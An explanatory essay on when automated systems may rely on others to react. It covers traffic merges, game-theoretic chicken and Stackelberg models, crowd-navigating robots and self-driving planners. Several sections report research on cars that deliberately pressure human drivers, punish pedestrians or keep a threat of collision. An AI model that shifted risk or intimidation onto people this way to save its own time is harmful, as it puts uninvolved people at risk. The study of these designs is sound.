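# When may an AI shift risk onto others by counting on them to adapt

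## What does it mean for a choice to be safe only because others react?

Some actions are harmless only because someone else reacts to them. For example, a driver pulls into a short gap and the driver behind brakes, or a negotiator refuses to compromise and the other side gives in. Reliance means choosing an action that is safe only if the other party reacts, and expecting that they will. The first mover is the party that acts first and creates the conflict, and the responder is the party whose reaction prevents the harm. People rely on one another this way every day, and engineers now build automated vehicles and bargaining programs that do it too.

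Suppose a car enters a motorway lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 15 m ahead of a car doing 25 m/s (90 km/h). The gap closes at 5 m/s, so the cars collide after 3 s if neither driver changes anything. To prevent that, the rear driver must slow by 5 m/s before the gap closes. The constant deceleration required is the closing speed squared divided by twice the remaining gap, a standard measure in traffic engineering found, for instance, in *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026).

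| Rear driver starts braking after | Gap left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 7.5 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 2.5 m | 5 m/s² |
| 3 s | none | too late |

Waiting one more second to brake raises the required deceleration from a gentle 1.7 m/s² to 5 m/s², which is hard enough to slide a bag off the seat. Waiting another half second makes the collision certain.

### The test for reliance

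The test is whether harm would follow if the other party carried on as before. In the merge it would, after 3 s, so the merging driver relies on the driver behind to react. If the merging driver had first matched the other car's speed of 25 m/s, or waited for it to pass, the driver behind could have carried on without harm.

Traffic researchers have worked with nearly the same idea since 1977, when they met in Oslo and defined a traffic conflict as road users approaching each other so closely that there is a "risk of collision if their movements remain unchanged" (quoted from the *TCT Manual 2018*, 2018). They often count anything under 3 s to collision as a conflict, according to *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025), which puts the merge right at the threshold. Their definition doesn't specify which road user caused the conflict, but the test for reliance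 concerns one party's choice. In the merge, that choice was the lane change, because both drivers could have held their courses indefinitely before it.

"Unchanged" also needs a careful definition. *HERMES* (2026) notes that the usual calculation works better for cars that follow one another or converge than for turning, crossing and evasive movements. On a bend, a driver's unchanged course has to mean following the road, since a straight line would lead into the barrier.

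The answer to the test is yes or no, but some choices lean on the responder far more than others. Robotics has formal terms for the difference. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved safety properties for robots that move among other moving things. A robot has passive safety if it is always at a standstill by the time anything hits it. Such a robot may still stop dead in front of a car that has no room left to brake. Passive friendly safety rules this out by requiring the robot to leave a distance of at least

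τV + V²/(2b),

where V is the other party's top speed, τ its longest reaction time and b its weakest braking. For a car at 10 m/s that reacts within 1.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s², the robot must leave 15 m for the reaction and 10 m for the braking.

The same formula works for the merge if V stands for the closing speed of 5 m/s. If the merging driver allows for a rear driver who reacts within 1.5 s and brakes at 3 m/s², the required gap is 11.7 m, so 15 m is enough. If the rear driver might take 2.5 s to react, the required gap rises to 16.7 m and 15 m is too short. Even a friendly first mover relies on the responder, but only for a reaction specified in advance, and it leaves room for that reaction. Whether the merge counts as safe therefore depends largely on how slow a responder the designer assumes.

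### Risk, burden and blame

The merging driver can shift three things onto the driver behind: residual risk, the burden of avoidance, and blame. They need not move together.

Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains because the responder may react late, wrongly or not at all. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² at most, its driver must start braking within about 2.7 s of the merge to avoid a collision. A driver who looks at a phone for that long will hit the car in front, even if other drivers would reliably have braked in time. The first mover usually shares this risk, since a collision damages both cars. An automated vehicle with nobody on board shares less of it, since only the vehicle can be harmed.

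The burden of avoidance is whatever the responder has to do or endure to prevent harm, and it exists even when nothing goes wrong. The rear driver brakes, gets a fright and loses time. After matching speeds, the driver also has to restore a safe gap. *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a section of The Highway Code, the official British guide, advises drivers on fast roads to keep at least two seconds behind the car in front, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. A driver who has braked just enough to avoid contact, and who then drops to 18 m/s to rebuild that distance, needs another 20 s. Crash statistics leave out this burden, so a thousand such merges without a collision look perfectly safe even though a thousand drivers had to brake.

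Courts, insurers and bystanders assign blame afterwards. When a car runs into the back of a stopped or stopping vehicle, New York law presumes that the rear driver was negligent. The rear driver can rebut this by showing that the other car made a sudden lane change, as New York Courts set out in a 2021 ruling. In *Scheker v Brown*, a 2011 New York case, one side testified that its car had stayed in a single lane throughout, while the other driver testified that the first car had cut in without signalling and then slowed down. The appeals court found that this conflict had to be resolved at trial, so blame for a merge can depend on a few seconds that only the two drivers saw.

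More exact definitions of responsibility have a different problem. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. In the paper's example, a man brakes at a yellow light with a lorry behind him that will hit him whether or not its driver brakes. Only the man in front could have made sure there was no collision, by driving on, so under this definition he is responsible and the lorry driver is not. In the merge, both drivers are responsible, because the first mover could have stayed out of the lane and the rear driver could have braked in time once the car was there. That may well be the right answer about responsibility, but it doesn't help divide the burden between them.

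*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures something narrower. Its score is the share of collision-free options that one party's move takes away from another, relative to the options that the normally expected move would have left. The paper calls a move with a positive score assertive and one with a negative score courteous.

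A simplified version for the merge leaves out steering and lets the rear driver choose any acceleration from braking at 8 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s². If the merging car had stayed in its own lane, the whole range would be safe. The merge makes 28 per cent of the range unsafe for a driver who responds at once and 70 per cent for one who responds after 2.5 s. If the driver takes about 2.7 s to respond, no safe option is left. George and colleagues treat this kind of causal responsibility as a possible precondition of blame. Blame also depends on things a score leaves out, such as what the parties knew and owed each other.

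### The game of chicken

Game theorists use the game of chicken to study why anyone would rely on another party this way and why the other party puts up with it. The game is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. Suppose two drivers reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. A driver who goes while the other yields loses nothing. A driver who yields loses 5, whatever the other does. If both go, they crash, and each loses 1,000. The table lists the first driver's loss first.

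| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver yields** | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **First driver goes** | 0, 5 | 1,000, 1,000 |

A player's best response is the action that serves them best, given what the other player does. If the other driver yields, the best response is to go, for a loss of 0 instead of 5. If the other driver goes, the best response is to yield, for a loss of 5 instead of 1,000. So there are two stable outcomes, each with one driver going and the other yielding. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver can do better by switching alone. Because the game is symmetrical, the losses don't determine which driver gets to go.

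In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, with the same probability p of going. A driver who goes then loses 1,000p on average, and one who yields loses 5. A driver is willing to randomise only if these losses are equal, so p = 5/1,000, or once in 200 encounters. Both drivers go with probability 1/200 × 1/200, or once in 40,000 encounters.

The drivers gain nothing from this gamble. In 40,000 encounters, each driver goes 200 times and saves 1,000 by avoiding 200 yields, but loses 1,000 in the one crash. Each loses an average of 5 per encounter, the same as a driver who always yields. In about 99 per cent of encounters, both drivers yield and wait while the bridge is empty. Repeated encounters also let reputations form, for example when pedestrians learn that a certain kind of car always stops.

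### Commitment

The outcome changes if one driver can visibly commit to going. In the classic illustration, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver now faces a choice between 5 and 1,000, and yields. Giving up an option has made the first driver better off, an observation at the root of the economist Thomas Schelling's work on threats. This works only if the commitment is hard to reverse and the other side sees it in time. A merging car meets both conditions fairly well, because once it is in the lane, the rear driver can see it and gains nothing by arguing about who should have waited.

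A leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, models this order of play. The leader works out the follower's best response to each possible move, then picks the move with the best result for the leader. At the bridge, the leader goes because the follower will then yield and the leader loses 0, whereas if the leader yielded, the follower would go and the leader would lose 5.

In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) tested this reasoning on one-tenth-scale cars at a crossing. Each car's software planned 1.5 s ahead and selected the acceleration with the lowest total penalty for departing from the desired speed, control effort and closeness to the other car. The cars passed in order when one was the leader and the other the follower, but both waited when both were followers. When they had no assigned order and started from equal positions,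 both stopped and stayed there.

Two leaders collided when tested on physical model cars, although one had yielded in simulation. The researchers attribute the difference to noisy estimates of position and speed on the physical cars. The simulated result was hardly reassuring either, because the cars' centres passed 2.3 cm apart, less than the width of a model car. The paper lists only one outcome for each set-up, so the collision shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

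A leader in these experiments gave way to a car that held its speed and never reacted. The software recalculated continually, and the penalty for going became too high as the predicted collision drew near. "Leader" was therefore an assumption about the other car that the software could abandon, not a binding commitment. This kind of planning is only as good as its model of the follower. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) identifies that model, including the follower's response delay, as the main difficulty. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists the need for such a model in methods that treat a merging automated vehicle as the leader.

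In the bridge example, whether the first mover should go depends on how often the responder misses the commitment. If the responder misses it once in 100 encounters, the first mover loses 10 on average by going, twice what it loses by yielding. If the responder misses it once in 1,000, the first mover loses only 1 on average, and going is clearly the better choice. The responder still loses 5 in each of the other 999 encounters and 1,000 in the one where it misses the commitment, but the first mover's calculation includes neither loss.

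### Settled rules and created conflicts

A driver who goes through a green light also depends on others. If a car approaching the red light on the cross street keeps its current speed, the two may collide. But the driver on the cross street has to stop for the red light whether or not anyone is coming. The driver with the green light relies on the other driver to obey a rule they both know, and doesn't make that rule any harder to obey. The merging driver, by contrast, creates a burden that would not otherwise exist.

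A traffic light at the bridge is a way to choose between the two stable outcomes. If it favours each driver half the time and both obey, nobody crashes and each driver's average loss is 2.5, half that in the random equilibrium. Each driver also does best by obeying if the other obeys.

The Highway Code makes much the same distinction. Drivers must obey traffic lights. Before changing lane, they should make sure that they will not force anyone else to change course or speed, a condition that the 15 m merge plainly fails. But whether a merge is acceptable also depends on the traffic. The Code recommends merging in turn in very slow traffic, such as at roadworks, where the driver behind expects to let someone in, but not at high speed.

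Even a settled rule leaves some risk, because people run red lights and the Code's rules never give anyone right of way. Under the Code, drivers should also slow down and hold back when someone pulls out in front of them at a junction. This advice prevents collisions, but it also means that a driver who breaks the rules by going first can expect considerate drivers to make room.

A final offer in a negotiation can create a conflict in the same way. A seller names a last price an hour before the deadline and stops answering the phone, so the buyer must accept it or lose a deal they both want. The burden of avoidance is the buyer's concession, and the residual risk is the chance that the buyer walks away or reads the offer too late.

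## What happens to a machine that always gives way?

An engineer can avoid relying on other people by building a machine that gives way in every conflict. This machine creates few burdens for others, but it may not get anywhere. In a dense crowd, every path may be unsafe unless people move. On a street, people may learn that they can always go first.

### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) examines how robots plan a path through a crowd. Once the crowd is complex enough, the robot's planning software rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though a person could walk through the same crowd. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

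One cause is uncertainty about where people will move. Suppose a robot can predict a person's velocity only to within 0.3 m/s in any direction. After 5 s, the person could be anywhere in a circle of radius 1.5 m, which covers about 7 m². In a cafeteria with one person per 2 m², these circles overlap and leave almost no free floor.

Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better prediction helps a robot in a sparse crowd but not in a dense one. When people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it has no gap to pass through, even if it forecasts their paths perfectly. People get through such crowds because everyone shifts a little to make room. A planner doesn't account for this if it assumes that each person's path stays the same whatever the robot does. In one trial, such a planner sent the robot on a detour so wide that it hit a wall.

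Trautman's remedy was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The calculation starts with how likely each path is on its own. For every pair of agents and every moment, it then multiplies by

1 − α exp(−d/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily closeness counts. The factor falls to 1 − α if two agents would touch and approaches 1 if they stay far apart. The most probable combination is therefore one in which everyone bends their path a little, and the robot follows its own part of it. This is reliance, because the robot heads for gaps that will open only if people move.

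In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues compared planners for a robot crossing 6 m of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of a person and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision. They counted each of these stops as an unsafe run.

| What the planner predicted | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately, with likely destinations | 126 | 63% |
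| Everyone together | 89 | 28% |
| Everyone together, with likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

Another planner drove straight towards the goal, as fast as it could without risking a collision. It was always safe, but in crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for them to thin out.

The planners that predicted everyone together also failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre, and the operator's presence near the robot probably affected how people behaved. People also had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, they hardly saw an early version with a camera and a laptop on top. The researchers then gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

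### Why people might step in front of a cautious car

The cafeteria's customers had little to gain by holding up the robot, but a pedestrian can save time by making a car wait. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses the game of chicken to analyze the consequences. An earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), notes that pedestrians usually yield to cars today even when they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. They need not fear this from an automated vehicle that reliably stops, so they can cross whenever it has room to brake.

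Suppose a pedestrian can save 10 seconds by stepping out, and considers a collision as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. Stepping out is then worthwhile if the chance of a collision is below one in a million. The pedestrian should wait if one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, but go if only one automated vehicle in 10 million does.

Millard-Ball expects this to slow cars so much in dense city centres that some people will walk or cycle instead. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements and penalising jaywalkers, or by giving more streets to pedestrians.

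Whether the pedestrians are exploiting the car depends on who should have gone first. Someone who steps out wherever they like makes the passengers wait when the rules require the pedestrian to, but someone who finally claims a right of way that drivers used to ignore takes nothing from the passengers. Both would slow the car, so a drop in its average speed wouldn't show that people were abusing its caution.

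Millard-Ball had not yet tested the theory himself when UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* reported on it. He had always spotted the cars too late to step in front of one.

### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

Economic games provide some evidence. In the Trust game, player one either ends the game, which gives both players 30 points, or lets player two decide. Player two can give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave player one with nothing. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran this game and another in Japan and compared the results with those of their 2021 study in the United States. The table gives the share of second players who chose 70 points each.

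| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 75% | 34% |
| **Japan** | 66% | 56% |

Player two already knew that the partner had cooperated, so the Americans who took the 100 points weren't protecting themselves against a selfish choice by the AI. Americans who had exploited an AI in either game also felt little guilt, rating it 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while their Japanese counterparts rated theirs 2.5. The difference between human and AI partners in Japan was small enough to be due to chance.

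The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Americans cooperated with 49 per cent of human partners and 36 per cent of AI partners, while in Japan the two rates were almost identical. People may therefore exploit a cautious machine more in some countries than in others.

Most of the earlier evidence comes from Western countries. *The art of compensation* summarises a review of more than 90 experiments, which found that people behave more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial, and that they try to exploit the artificial ones.

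Cooperating unconditionally may make this worse. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated with fair language-model agents about as often as with humans, but less often with selfish agents and also less often with agents that always cooperated.

These games involve small sums and no physical danger. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used an online game that was a little closer to real traffic. A participant and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the automated car always backed off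 the bridge if the participant drove onto it. Of the 18 participants in this group, 16 pushed in at least once, and all 16 did it again. One of them explained that "the other car was completely submissive".

### Punishing people who push in

For a second group, Cooper and colleagues programmed the car to retaliate. If a participant pushed in, the car took the bridge first in the next round and crossed it slowly, sounding its horn, until the participant could earn no more than 2 cents. Of the 31 people in this group who pushed in at least once, only 17 did it again. In the simplified game the researchers used to calculate the punishment, pushing in gained a person about 2 cents and cost them at least 8 cents in the next round.

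They call this a Stackelberg punishment, after the leader-follower game. The car chooses the policy π that maximises

V_car(π, M(π)), provided that V_person(π, M(π)) ≤ θ,

where M(π) is the person's best response to the policy, V_car and V_person are the resulting payoffs, and θ is the most that the person may earn. A severe punishment can also cost the car time, so the calculation finds the cheapest one that keeps the person's earnings below the cap.

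Without the cap, the car's best policy was to take the bridge first every time, even when the person had the right of way. The mathematics does not account for whose turn it is, so the researchers added this by letting the car punish people only after they had broken the right-of-way rule.

The car sounded its horn whenever it punished someone, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the horn. A bigger problem is that each participant met the same car 20 times. On a real street, the car would have to recognise a pedestrian who had pushed in before, perhaps by sharing images across a whole fleet. If it punished the next person to come along instead, it would be punishing someone innocent. Blocking a real bridge would also delay everyone queuing behind the offender.

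### A small chance of not yielding

A car that makes its threat during the encounter doesn't need to recognise anyone. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) modelled such a threat in a game they later named Sequential Chicken. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) set out the model and tested it on a real vehicle.

The model divides both paths into boxes and time into turns. At turn t, the car is y boxes and the pedestrian x boxes from the point where the paths cross. On each turn, both choose at the same moment between SLOW, which moves them one box, and FAST, which moves them two. They can't stop, swerve or signal. If both are in box 0 or 1 at the same time, they crash, and each suffers a loss called U_crash, measured in seconds. Otherwise they lose only the time they spend going slowly.

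The value of a position, v(y, x, t), is the pair of results that the two players can expect from there. It equals the value of this game:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Car SLOW** | v(y−1, x−1, t+1) | v(y−1, x−2, t+1) |
| **Car FAST** | v(y−2, x−1, t+1) | v(y−2, x−2, t+1) |

Each cell is the value of a later position, so a computer first finds the Nash equilibrium for the positions nearest the crossing point, then uses those results to solve the positions one turn earlier, and continues backwards. If the players are equally placed, the model uses the equilibrium in which both choose at random.

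A simplified version shows the pattern. Suppose the players are level, and stay level whenever they make the same choice. Each slow move costs 0.5 s, and if only one player goes slowly, the other passes first and the game ends. If they are still level after the last turn, they crash and each loses 100 s. Let V be the loss that each can expect if they are still level after the current turn, and p the chance that the other player goes fast. Going fast then costs pV on average, and going slowly costs 0.5 + (1 − p)V. In equilibrium these are equal, so each player yields with probability

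1 − p = 1/2 − 0.25/V.

| Turns left | Chance that each player yields |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14% |
| 7 | 38% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 1 | just under 50% |

With ten turns to go, the players will crash about once in 400 encounters. The car can't remove this risk for long by secretly planning to yield on the last turn. Once pedestrians know about the plan, they lose nothing by going fast on that turn, so they have no reason to yield earlier.

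However, the threat doesn't reduce the car's loss in a given encounter. With ten turns to go, each player can expect to lose about 0.6 s, counting the risk of a crash. A car that yields at once loses only 0.5 s, and the pedestrian loses nothing. In this version, the threat helps the car only if it leads to fewer conflicts, because pedestrians step out less often when they know that the car may not stop.

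Fox and colleagues found that some chance of collision must remain when the players' positions are the only signal of what they intend. They suggest that other signals and controls could reduce it.

### Testing the threat on pedestrians

Soni and Fox used OpenPodcar2, a small vehicle that carries one passenger, and asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each. The software estimated when the pedestrian and the vehicle would reach the crossing point. If the times were close enough for a collision, it used the model to choose between full and half speed every half second.

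To make the threat real, the researchers had to remove pedestrians from the vehicle's map of obstacles, which disabled its usual collision avoidance. The passenger was the safeguard, holding down a switch that cut the power when released.

The pedestrian and the vehicle were in conflict in 572 of the 5,773 recorded data points, and the pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of these conflicts. That doesn't show who would go first on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after a pedestrian had gone first, and further away after a pedestrian had given way.

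The model predicted fairly well how the pedestrians' chance of yielding rose between 4 m and 1 m from the crossing point. Within the last metre, almost everyone yielded, whereas the model predicted that about half would.

A crash cost of 3 s best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour, whereas the vehicle's software had assumed 100 s. Taken literally, the lower figure means that a pedestrian would accept a one-in-six chance of a collision to save half a second. But a collision would have done little harm, because the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s and participants had to place one foot on every tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. Participants had also been told that the passenger would step in if anyone was at risk. The model also treats a near miss within the same box as a crash, so the 3 s may partly measure discomfort.

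The vehicle didn't hit anyone, but the passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Their behaviour makes the results less realistic, but they pushed in because they expected the vehicle to stop, which fits Millard-Ball's argument. Everyone faced the same software, so the experiment can't show whether the threat saves time compared with a vehicle that always yields.

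### Can discomfort replace danger?

Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle may not need to threaten a collision to deter pedestrians. Entering someone's personal space is a much smaller penalty, but the vehicle can impose it far more often. In the model, guaranteed discomfort equivalent to losing 3 seconds deters a pedestrian as much as a 3-in-10-million chance of a collision equivalent to losing 10 million seconds.

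A threat of collision is objectionable because the designer deliberately keeps a chance of injury to save time. If nobody is on board, only the pedestrian can get hurt. The threat also doesn't deter people who don't notice it, such as small children or someone looking at a phone, yet they face the same risk as everyone else.

Discomfort is better in this respect, but only if the vehicle can still stop in time. At 0.2 m/s, a vehicle can come very close to someone without much danger. A car that passes half a metre from a pedestrian at 10 m/s could not stop if the pedestrian stumbled into its path, so threatening discomfort at that speed also risks injury. This limits the idea to places where vehicles move at walking pace, such as car parks and shared pedestrian areas.

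Even there, the vehicle would be intimidating people on purpose. Nervous pedestrians would give way most often, and bold ones might learn that the vehicle never does anything worse and ignore it. A vehicle that crowded everyone would also intimidate people who had the right of way. The rule Cooper and colleagues used, under which the car acts only against someone who has pushed in, would solve this last problem but not the others.

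### When two machines both give way

Two machines that always give way can get stuck waiting for each other, as Kataria, Yan and Liu's model cars did when both planned as followers. Evidence from real streets is thinner. DMNews' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a video of two driverless Waymo taxis on a street with room for only one. Both hesitated and kept trying to edge past, and they took far longer than human drivers would have. They seem to have been giving way to each other, but a bystander's video can't show what the software was doing.

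Caution didn't start the better-documented standoffs, though it may have prolonged them. On 6 December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two of them appeared to have hit each other, and the third stopped when it reached them (ABC30, *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*, 2025). The street cleared only after a Waymo employee arrived (Jalopnik, *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*). In Austin in 2026, a Tesla Cybercab got stuck between two Waymos after one of them turned into the wrong lane (Alvarez, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, 2026).

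Two machines can break a deadlock without threatening each other. Suppose that on each attempt, each machine creeps forward with probability 1/2 and stops if the other has moved too. Exactly one moves in half of all attempts, so the deadlock lasts two attempts on average. If one company runs both cars, it can also decide which goes first.

Cars from different companies need a shared rule, because without one each company can save its passengers time by making its cars drive a little more assertively than the others. Millard-Ball warned that automated vehicles might worsen congestion by cutting in front of each other, because the vehicle being cut off could be relied on to brake.

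## How does a self-driving car work out how far others will yield?

Suppose an automated vehicle could merge into a 15 m gap, with a faster car approaching from behind. The vehicle waits if its software predicts that the other driver will keep the same speed, but merges if the software calculates that the driver would brake rather than crash. Some recent software makes no explicit prediction and relies on behaviour it learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation.

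### Staying out of the way

Traditional planning software first predicts the paths of the other cars, then looks for a path that keeps clear of them. The prediction may be a crude assumption that everyone keeps their current speed, or it may come from a detailed model of human driving. Either way, the software finishes the prediction before choosing the vehicle's own path, so the prediction cannot depend on which path the vehicle chooses.

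Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that this makes cars defensive and hard for other drivers to read. In the merge, the vehicle would let the other car pass and pull in behind it, which works if the next gap is long enough. In dense traffic, every gap may require someone to brake. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, point out that a controller that yields to everyone there, including drivers who were about to let it in, may never merge. Trautman's robot froze in the cafeteria for much the same reason.

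### Planning through the other driver's reaction

Sadigh and colleagues replaced the fixed prediction with a calculation of how the driver would respond to each plan the car might choose:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R)),

where u_H*(x₀, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H).

Here x₀ is the current state of the road, including both cars' positions and speeds. The car's plan, u_R, is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands for the next few moments, and u_H is the same for the human driver. The reward functions R_R and R_H score how well things turn out for the car and for the human. "Argmax" means the choice that gives the highest score.

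This is a leader-follower game with the car as leader. The second line gives the human's best response to a given plan, and the first line gives the plan that scores highest for the car. The car carries out only the first step of the plan and then recalculates.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) models the human driver's reward function, R_H, as a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars. People drive in a simulator, and an algorithm finds the weights that best explain what they did, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm allows for imperfect driving by assuming the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to exp(R_H), so a sequence that scores one point less is about 2.7 times less likely.

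To improve a plan, the software also needs to know how the driver's response shifts when the plan shifts slightly. At the best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it must still be zero after the shift. This gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R,

which is how far the driver yields for each unit of pressure from the car.

For example, suppose the car cuts a metres into the gap that the driver behind wants to keep, and the driver drops back h metres. The driver dislikes dropping back and dislikes any part of the gap still missing, so the driver's reward is R_H = −h² − (a − h)². The formula gives 2/4, so the driver drops back half a metre for every metre the car takes. Let the car's reward be 2a − (a − h)², so it gains from cutting in but dislikes being too close.

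| | Car expects no reaction | Car counts on the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Space the car takes | 1 m | 4 m |
| Distance the driver drops back | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| Car's reward | 1.75 | 4 |
| Driver's reward | −0.5 | −8 |

The car that counts on the other driver's reaction takes four times as much space as one that doesn't, and leaves that driver 16 times worse off. Its software calculates the driver's reward to predict the reaction, but gives that reward no weight in the car's own score. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners of this kind are making cars more aggressive, and proposes adding a penalty for discourtesy.

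### A driver who sees the plan and never misses it

A real driver has to guess the car's plan from what it has done so far. Sadigh assumes this guess is correct, reasoning that people can extrapolate well enough over such a short time. The modelled driver therefore knows about a lane change before it begins and responds as well as possible. The driver also treats the plan as fixed, so never tries to make the car back down.

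The calculation then leaves out residual risk. If the driver's best response is to brake, the planner can use that braking almost as if it came from the car's own brakes. At the one-lane bridge, this would mean assuming that the other driver always sees the commitment.

Sadigh made these simplifications because solving the full game, in which neither side knows the other's preferences, takes far too much computation, and because people don't work out equilibria while driving. A driver who reacts sensibly to what the car seems to be doing may well be a more realistic model than a perfect game player. But Sadigh acknowledges that the model would fail in adversarial situations, and that using it on the road would require more attention to safety and better models of users.

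### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people who had held a licence for at least two years. They drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control runs, the automated car earned rewards only for avoiding collisions and going fast. In the other runs, it also earned one for making the human driver do something specific.

| Rewarded effect on the human | What the automated car did | Result compared with control runs |
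|---|---|---|
| Driving slower | Merged in front | Lower speed, F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| Moving left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved towards the free lane, F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| Crossing a junction first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

Each of these overall differences would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the planner had no effect. The software found the manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed, by searching for plans that would produce the desired reaction. The drivers moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

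The study shows that a car can deliberately change how people drive. It provides less evidence about how safely a car can do this, because a collision in a simulator hurts nobody and a group of ten people includes few unusual drivers. The large test statistics come from many runs by the same ten people. The car's aim in these runs was also artificial, since few passengers want their car to slow down another driver. However, Sadigh and colleagues found that the planner would also merge in front of a human driver simply to reach its destination faster.

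### Testing a driver before relying on them

Later versions of the planner try to identify what sort of driver the car is dealing with. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) gives a lane-change example in which the car gives up the merge if it senses that the human is distracted. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car estimates the human's driving style and attention while it drives, partly by provoking a reaction.

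The car does this because information is part of its reward. Sadigh and colleagues write the reward as

H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ r_goal,

where b_t is the car's belief about the driver at time t, H measures the uncertainty in that belief, and λ sets how much progress towards the goal matters. If the car thinks that a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If it edges towards the lane and the driver's reaction makes it 90 per cent sure, 0.47 bits remain, so the car earns 0.53 for the information. In simulation and with real users, such probing worked significantly better than passive observation, according to Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*.

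When a self-driving car makes a small nudge to test whether a driver will yield, it need not rely on the driver yielding. If the driver carries on as before and the car can still pull back, no harm follows. But an attentive driver may brake anyway, which takes some effort even if the car never merges.

### When is yielding likely enough?

Suppose an automated vehicle loses 8 s if it waits for the next gap, and nothing if it merges and the driver behind yields. If the driver doesn't yield and the vehicle can't back out, they collide, which the designer treats as a loss of 100,000 s. If the vehicle can back out, it loses 12 s on a failed attempt, and one failed attempt in 1,000 also ends in a collision. The average loss from a failed attempt is then 112 s.

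| Chance that the driver yields | Average loss with no way out | Average loss with a way out |
|---|---|---|
| 99.995% | 5 s | 0.006 s |
| 99% | 1,000 s | 1.1 s |
| 95% | 5,000 s | 5.6 s |
| 90% | 10,000 s | 11.2 s |

The vehicle should merge whenever the loss is below 8 s. Without an escape route, this requires the driver to be at least 99.992 per cent likely to yield, whereas with one, about 93 per cent is enough. An escape route makes each attempt much safer, but it also lets the vehicle attempt to merge in front of many more drivers. Whenever yielding is in the driver's interest, a planner that assumes the driver will choose the best response treats the chance of yielding as 100 per cent and merges.

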